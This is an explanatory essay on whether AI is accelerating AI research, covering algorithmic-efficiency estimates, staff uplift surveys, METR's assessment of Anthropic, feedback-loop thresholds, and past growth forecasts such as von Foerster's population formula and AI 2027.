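The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Before that, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time, while a transformer can process all the pieces in parallel during training.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from this estimate and tried to find out where the gains had come from.

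In one set of experiments, researchers replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, 21.7, because some improvements have partly overlapping effects.

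The experiments left out three other kinds of improvement. Published estimates give a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Including them brings the total to about 76, still almost 300 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and subtracted the part that no model could eliminate. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the advantage almost doubles whenever the LSTM's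 compute grows tenfold.

Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and amount of training data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022
- 2.6 from everything else they included

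On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the gain, and both grow with compute. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The 2023 estimate extends the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is much stronger, because the advantage already grows within the range of the experiments.

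### Old discoveries that look like new progress

If a newer design's advantage over an older one grows with scale, companies can appear to be making algorithmic progress when they are only buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that use the same modern design but more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with ordinary transformers. At 63% a year, six years of chip purchases would look like a 19-fold improvement in algorithms.

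Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) · T

Here an algorithm is useful only up to the scale at which a company can run it. In the following example, researchers make all their discoveries before year 0, so A stays at 100 while compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

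| Year | T | C | Measured efficiency (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 2,025 | 45 |
| 2 | 203 | 20,250 | 100 |
| 3 | 911 | 91,125 | 100 |

Researchers discovered nothing in any of these three years, but someone using the usual method would conclude that they made huge progress in year 1, less in year 2 and none in year 3. If compute had stayed at 10, even an algorithm a thousand times better would have had no effect.

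This is another reason to doubt that past returns to research effort would hold if the number of chips were fixed. A slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for them. With fixed compute, human or AI researchers might instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Historical data can't settle this, because compute has grown throughout the period they cover.

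Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that helps at large scale could look worse than the old one in a small test. A laboratory short of compute might therefore reject the better algorithm.

### The electric motor

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology whose benefits came late. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach about half until around 1920.

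Factories had been built around a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long overhead shafts connected by belts to each machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-story buildings. This usually required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked.

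Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of the increase. An economist who tested the motor's effect in 1900 would have found almost nothing, and one who tried to explain the increase using only inventions of the 1920s would have missed the motor's contribution.

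David could compare industries that electrified at different speeds. This is more informative than a single national trend, though industries that were already doing well may have found it easier to pay for new factories. The electric motor needed expensive new buildings, much as the transformer needed expensive additional compute. How soon the motor's benefits arrived depended on how fast owners rebuilt, so its 40-year delay is no guide to how long AI will take.

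### Why did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In its original study of time horizons, METR found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but closer to four months for models from 2024 and early 2025.

The two findings agree closely. If 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, then 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on coding and other tasks with checkable answers.

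Both series are also short. These are the scores of four leading models in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 126 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 154 | 14 |

GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that they took more than a year to clearly pass it. This makes progress look slow before the break and fast after it. From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, the average gain is about 10 points a year, close to the 9.8 expected from growth in compute without any acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate uses many more models, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size depends a lot on where the comparison starts.

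Time horizons are even noisier. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Claude Mythos Preview followed a little over four months later, with a horizon that METR puts at 16 hours or more. If it was exactly 16 hours, the doubling time between the two models was about two and a half months, using the central estimate for Opus 4.5. With the margin of error for Opus 4.5, it could be anywhere from under two months to about seven, a range that just includes the old seven-month trend.

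At least four causes could explain a real acceleration, and each predicts something different.

| Cause | When progress should speed up | What should happen afterwards | Where gains should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | when companies start training them | a one-time gain, then the old pace | problems that take many steps |
| Faster growth in compute | after compute growth rises, plus a delay | the pace falls when compute growth falls | most tasks |
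| AI-assisted research | after AI becomes useful to researchers, plus a delay | the pace keeps rising if the loop is strong enough | companies with the best internal AI |
| Choice of benchmarks | when companies train for similar tasks | scores level off near the maximum | tasks like those in the benchmarks |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as ten times more training compute. At 6.5 points per log unit, that is about 15 points on the index, enough to explain an extra 7 points a year for about two years. The timing also roughly fits. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, five months after the break Epoch AI found, but few new leading models came out around that time, so the date of the break is imprecise.

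If this were the whole explanation, progress should have started returning to its old pace around mid-2026. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview shows no sign of a slowdown, but it came slightly too early to be a good test. Companies have also kept improving how they train models to reason, which could spread the gain over a longer period.

Compute fits the timing if the delay is about a year, because chip sales grew unusually fast in 2023. But the effect looks too small. For training compute alone to raise the index by an extra 7 points a year, it would have to grow about 13-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. With a one-year delay, the slower growth in chip sales since 2024 should also have slowed progress in 2025, but it didn't. Companies may have made up for the slower growth in sales by using a larger share of their chips for training.

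AI-assisted research probably came too late to start the acceleration. By early 2025, studies of how much AI speeds up engineers had not found a clear benefit. But AI assistance could have helped sustain the pace since then, as the gain from the first reasoning models ran out. If one cause took over from another in this way, the trend would look like a single straight line on a chart. As Burtsev notes, a process that has only just become self-amplifying can also look like ordinary acceleration at first.

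**The choice of benchmarks** mainly limits what the other three have to explain. Companies train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Progress may therefore have doubled in coding and mathematics and changed much less in work that is harder to score. Researchers could test this with tasks that companies have never trained models on, but these are expensive to create and grade.

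Reasoning models are the most plausible of the four explanations for how the acceleration began, since only they have about the right timing and size. It is much less clear why the acceleration has continued. Companies could answer much of the question by publishing how much compute each model used and how well it did before it was trained to reason.

The pauses of 2026 are too short to help. If the index rises 15 points a year, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would leave it about 0.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even if all progress had stopped. Anthropic's six-week postponement would leave it less than 2 points lower. Leading models released within weeks of each other can easily differ by that much.

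## What measurements say about the strength of the loop

Researchers can infer little from past trends about how strong the research loop is, so they have started to measure its links one by one. Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers into a single calculation in September 2026. Two of them, both economists, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. It is still useful because it turns a vague question about acceleration into one number that a laboratory could measure.

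### A threshold of about 15%

For self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- The first is the returns to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and assume that research effort also triples because staff and computing power have grown roughly that fast.
- The second is how many ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by one log unit, or 2.7-fold. They use 6.5, the figure for training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms work like extra compute.
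- The third is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. They have almost no evidence on this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The loop would be just strong enough if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) said that staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but the loop would be below the threshold even if it were correct.

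The first row of the table is the paper's result. The other rows are not in the paper and come from changing one assumption at a time in the same formula. The percentages are continuous growth rates, so the larger ones slightly understate ordinary percentage growth.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed | Share of the threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift spread evenly over 16 points, returns of 1 | 9% | 15% | 56% |
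| Returns of 0.5 | 9% | 31% | 28% |
| Returns of 2 | 9% | 8% | 113% |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 113% |
| Twofold uplift | 4% | 15% | 28% |
| Human work is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 19% |

Returns of 2 are within the range of published estimates. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which implies returns of about 2.1 if effort triples over the same period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. But their average value for λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Extra researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work, so it is more likely that some of the progress attributed to people came from growing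 computing power.

Returns could also be lower than 1. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, either algorithmic efficiency is also growing much faster or returns are falling.

The timing of the uplift matters just as much. An AI system that can't finish a programming task may save a researcher no time, while a slightly better one saves hours. If the whole fourfold gain came within the last nine points, the loop would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

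The last row, by contrast, suggests a weaker loop. Research also needs chips for experiments, and the supply of chips doesn't quadruple when staff work four times as fast. One estimate puts salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. If human work is given that weight, a fourfold uplift in it raises total research effort by only about 59%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the missing number, using laboratories' spending. Older research implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. If a laboratory spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point would then add only 1.5–3% to its research effort. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half the budget on them. The 15–30% figure could easily be wrong, because it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks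 and different generations of models. No laboratory has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

### How much faster people work with AI

Most of the uncertainty is about uplift, and the studies with the best designs have found the smallest effects.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. The trial tested early-2025 tools on large, mature codebases, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold for longer.

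METR reported newer data in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out zero effect. The trial's design had also become less reliable, because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI. These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

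Surveys give higher estimates. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in early 2026 put their uplift at 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about fourfold with Mythos Preview and about twelvefold with the best internal model in October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October figure is twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures were right and the internal model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5, the loop would already be past the 15% threshold, but the internal model's score isn't public.

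There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and wording. The October figure comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, and METR calls these very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

It is also unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one precise definition of a fourfold uplift. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current AI tools and a staff who have no AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a fourfold uplift in this sense very unlikely.

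Someone can honestly report a fourfold gain on a task even if AI has saved them much less time than that suggests. Suppose AI lets a researcher make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour. That is a twelvefold gain, but if the researcher would never have spent an hour on the chart, AI has saved almost no time.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, discusses this figure in an essay. One reader argues in response that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each line of code still needs as much of that work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that needs less thought or is worth less. Kwa's own estimate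 depends on modelling assumptions that some of his colleagues reject.

### What the laboratories measure about themselves

Laboratories have started to measure how much of the work AI does, instead of asking staff how much faster it makes them. Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work, says the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

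The 26% figure can't be turned into a speed-up without knowing how AI affects the rest of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with much of the other 74%, and the 26% may consist mainly of easy work or of tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a measure closer to research judgement, based on comparing decisions about what to do next in a research project. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

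OpenAI reports on complete tasks instead. In September, people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that its agents finished successfully. GPT-6 Astra also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In published tests from both companies, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but do badly on complex debugging.

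None of these indicators can be compared across companies. Anthropic measures a share of all research work, OpenAI counts interventions in tasks it selected, and each company uses its own definition of success. The figures of 26% at one and "more than half" at the other are therefore not evidence that either is ahead.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It measures the pace of progress directly instead of relying on what staff believe about their productivity. METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,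 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

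The result depends heavily on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. With models from all developers, METR gets only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more for benchmarks. Other methods of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

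Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If METR is right, the extra progress came from better algorithms and data, and their improvement must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, compute growing 4.5-fold a year adds about 9.8 ECI points and algorithms add about 7.1, for a total of 17. To reach 34 points with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to add about 24, or 3.4 times as much as before. Even at METR's lower figure, a 1.4-fold speedup in overall progress, algorithms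 would have to improve almost twice as fast. These estimates are rough because Anthropic's index and compute growth may differ from those in the calibration.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. If so, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast at a company where staff feel 12 times as productive with the best model.

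The 80% is the hardest number to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most here. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

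The finding about training compute also leaves out the chips used for experiments and for running agents. If Anthropic added those chips much faster than before, part of the speed-up came from higher spending rather than from better AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing for himself, mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

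### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The heads of the leading laboratories say AI is already speeding up AI research. In September, Dario Amodei gave this as a main reason for slowing down, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. But Anthropic's August public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

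The company was less certain in its private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2 and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

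Anthropic's factor of 2 describes how much faster progress is now, which could be a one-off jump from adopting coding agents. That is different from meeting the 15% threshold, which requires each further improvement to add enough to keep progress speeding up without more staff or chips, both of which Anthropic has been adding.

This is why METR's result doesn't refute the main claim of the technology writer Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues gives similar numbers if human work is a third of research effort: about 5 times as strong with a fourfold uplift, and about 11 times with a twofold one. Under other defensible assumptions, the formula implies that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, so Naam's multiple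 is best read as one end of a wide range.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives four reasons to doubt that the loop is strong: AI automates only short pieces of research in OpenAI's data, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, further progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report has weakened the last reason, at least for one company and for tasks that are easy to check, but it doesn't contradict the others.

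The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it takes more to produce than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Every model of the loop includes this effect, so the disagreement is about its size. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI quickly went from useless to extraordinary by pursuing many neglected ideas with great persistence. That would produce a large jump, but whether it would last depends on how many neglected ideas there are, as in the apple-picking model.

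METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Measurements that could settle it

A laboratory could measure the missing number directly by randomly assigning research teams an older or a newer model and comparing what they achieve. If the loop were at the threshold, a newer model one ECI point ahead would make teams about 15% more productive, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between teams. A model five points ahead would make them a little more than twice as productive. The hard part is defining a result that counts as research progress and appears within weeks.

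In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to test whether a shortage of compute would stop a software-only explosion. A laboratory could randomise labour and compute across its teams, but it would learn little from only doubling the labour, because the predicted effects are close together. Under the earlier formula for research effort, with equal weights, twice the labour raises effort by 33% if labour and compute are strong complements (σ = 0.5), by 41% if σ is 1, and by 46% if they are good substitutes (σ = 2). Ten times the labour raises effort 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.3-fold. These effects are much easier to tell apart, but an increase in labour that large is realistic only with AI agents.

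Other measurements need only disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024
- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- the share of technical advances that AI produces
- how well AI systems do on real problems in training language models, for a given amount of money, compared with people and with mixed teams

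Spending shares may be the most valuable of these. They are ordinary accounting figures that show how useful a company thinks each input is. A company that moves money from salaries and experiments to running agents presumably expects more from the agents.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments consider making companies report such figures to regulators and independent auditors in a standard form. Confidential reporting would avoid McCandlish's problem of giving competitors a recipe. The proposal also covers how companies supervise the AI systems they use in research, and incidents involving those systems.

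Outsiders can watch indirect signs such as the price of renting chips, which Todd suggested in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work and its price should rise. Prices did seem to be rising, but a surge in customers would have had the same effect. Todd thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

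## How forecasts have used feedback models, and how they have fared

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. For three decades, the formula's forecasts were more accurate than most demographers', but the population was about 8.3 billion shortly before the predicted date, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula relied on the same kind of reinforcing loop as models of an intelligence explosion.

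### The population forecast that ended in infinity

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with hazards and grows faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the population and τ is the number of years until November 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. From 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and so on. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%.

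| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The loop behind the formula was probably real. Ord mentions work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the formula's good fit could reflect a loop in which more people produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive.

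Ediev says recent population growth came mainly from a fall in child mortality, which could not continue at the same pace once few children died. People also began to want smaller families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The feedback loop broke because more knowledge no longer led to more people.

The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to a biologist quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, but the population stayed above von Foerster's forecast curve until about 1993. In 1987 *Science* published an article by Umpleby called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". A forecaster who compared the actual growth rate with the rate the formula required would have noticed the problem earlier. By 2000 the formula required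 growth of 3.7% a year, and actual growth was about 1.3%.

Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they estimated their own error at about ten years. But the shrinking margin of error isn't evidence that the curve will continue, because they assumed that it would in each calculation.

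The date was also less certain than it looked. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this kind of curve fits only from about 1700 to 2000 and that population grew more slowly before then. In his own fit, population becomes infinite in 2030. He cites researchers who got dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 by changing the exponent slightly. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100.

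Von Foerster's equation had the population becoming infinite on his 115th birthday, but he didn't expect that to happen. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he expected society to develop a "people-stat", a stabilising loop that would work like a thermostat. The forecast described what would happen if nothing changed, but birth rates did change.

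Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the broken link. Wealth stopped producing more people, but it could buy more AI researchers.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built one of the first detailed models of this possibility. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone run the model with other assumptions.

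Capability in the model depends on effective compute. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the main numbers. Training GPT-4 took about 10^24 operations, and the central estimate for training AI that can do everything is 10^35. Going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them most likely requires about 10,000 times more effective compute, though the range runs from ten times to a billion times.

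Two loops speed up the growth of effective compute. Impressive AI attracts investment, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips. Davidson assumed that most investors would react only after a "wake-up" date, probably around 2034. He also assumed that AI labour can only partly make up for shortages of chips and other inputs. His setting is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, which makes AI labour and those inputs complements.

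He gives a rough calculation of how strong the research loop could become:

- About 20,000 people now do high-quality software research, and software doubles in efficiency every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
- By the time AI can do all the research, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
- A company that spent four months training such a system could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the same chips.

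The copies would take about two weeks to do 4 million researcher-years of work if they divided it evenly. Davidson says it would take roughly a month. It could take much longer if the copies interfere with one another's work.

In the model's central scenario, AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2043, about three years after it can do 20% of them. Davidson expected AI far beyond human ability within another year. The feedback loop only partly explains the short transition. Effective compute grows tenfold a year early in the scenario, and even at that constant rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years.

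The main worry raised in Astral Codex Ten is that Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, most of them guesses. A modeller who gets a strange result tends to reconsider the guesses until the result looks sensible, and the model's date of 2043 was close to what many people in the field already believed. The best reply is that the acceleration still occurs under most changes to the parameters, even though the date moves a lot. Davidson also had no common opinion about the length of the transition to match. However, the model's own "conservative" settings remove the acceleration.

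The assumption about investors has fared worst. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already called 2034 far too late, and the largest cloud companies' capital spending has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Kannegieter reviewed the model and gave five arguments for later dates, but the model's clearest error so far was a date that was too late.

### Epoch AI's economic model

In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, investment depends on how much it will earn. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, and another determines which tasks AI can automate with that compute. A third calculates how much the economy produces and how much of that people consume or invest. Automation raises output, which pays for more computing power.

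The model slows this loop with adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. Suppose a company wants to build $10 billion of data centres, and building $x billion in one year adds a surcharge of $0.05x² billion. Building everything in one year costs $15 billion, while spreading it evenly over two years costs $12.5 billion. Unlike a fixed delay, an adjustment cost lets a company get its chips sooner by paying more.

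In the basic version, a planner who knows how the simulation will unfold decides how much to invest, so the model is poorly suited to studying overshoot.

With its default settings, *GATE* simulates trillions of dollars of AI investment very early, much more than companies actually invested in 2025. Either investors were missing an enormous opportunity, or the model makes automation too easy or too profitable. Epoch AI responds that *GATE* is an early attempt meant for comparing scenarios, and that users can add uncertainty and other obstacles. This is reasonable, but it means the model's dates and growth rates shouldn't count as forecasts.

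### A simulation of software-only acceleration

Davidson returned to the research loop in 2025. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, he and Tom Houlden held the number of chips fixed and assumed that AI had just taken over all AI research, so their simulation does not predict when that will happen.

The result depends on the size of the initial speed-up in research, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from wide ranges, about 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up and about 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years' would.

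The forecast of four years of progress in one year depends much less on the feedback loop than the forecast of ten. If software normally provides half of AI progress, software research that is eight times as fast produces four years of progress in one year, even if it never speeds up further. Ten years of progress would require software research to average 20 times its old speed, so in most cases it would have to keep accelerating. The 60% therefore depends largely on the size of the initial jump.

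Nobody has measured any of the three quantities for an AI workforce, so the probabilities mostly reflect the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. They present the results as rough, and their range for returns includes values below 1, at which progress fades. But a wide range doesn't correct for a wrong growth equation. The simulation uses a smooth equation, so Ord's objection that real improvements arrive one generation at a time applies to it.

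### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It is a detailed story about a fictional company whose AI takes over research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The story tracks the research loop with a multiplier, which measures how much faster algorithms improve with AI assistance than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by the end of that year, and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 AI can do all the coding, but the multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still need chips and coding is only part of research. By September the multiplier is about 50.

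The multiplier applies only to algorithms. If algorithms provide half of all progress and computing power provides the other half at its usual pace, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast.

The team extended METR's trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could do all the coding. They gave nearly half the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

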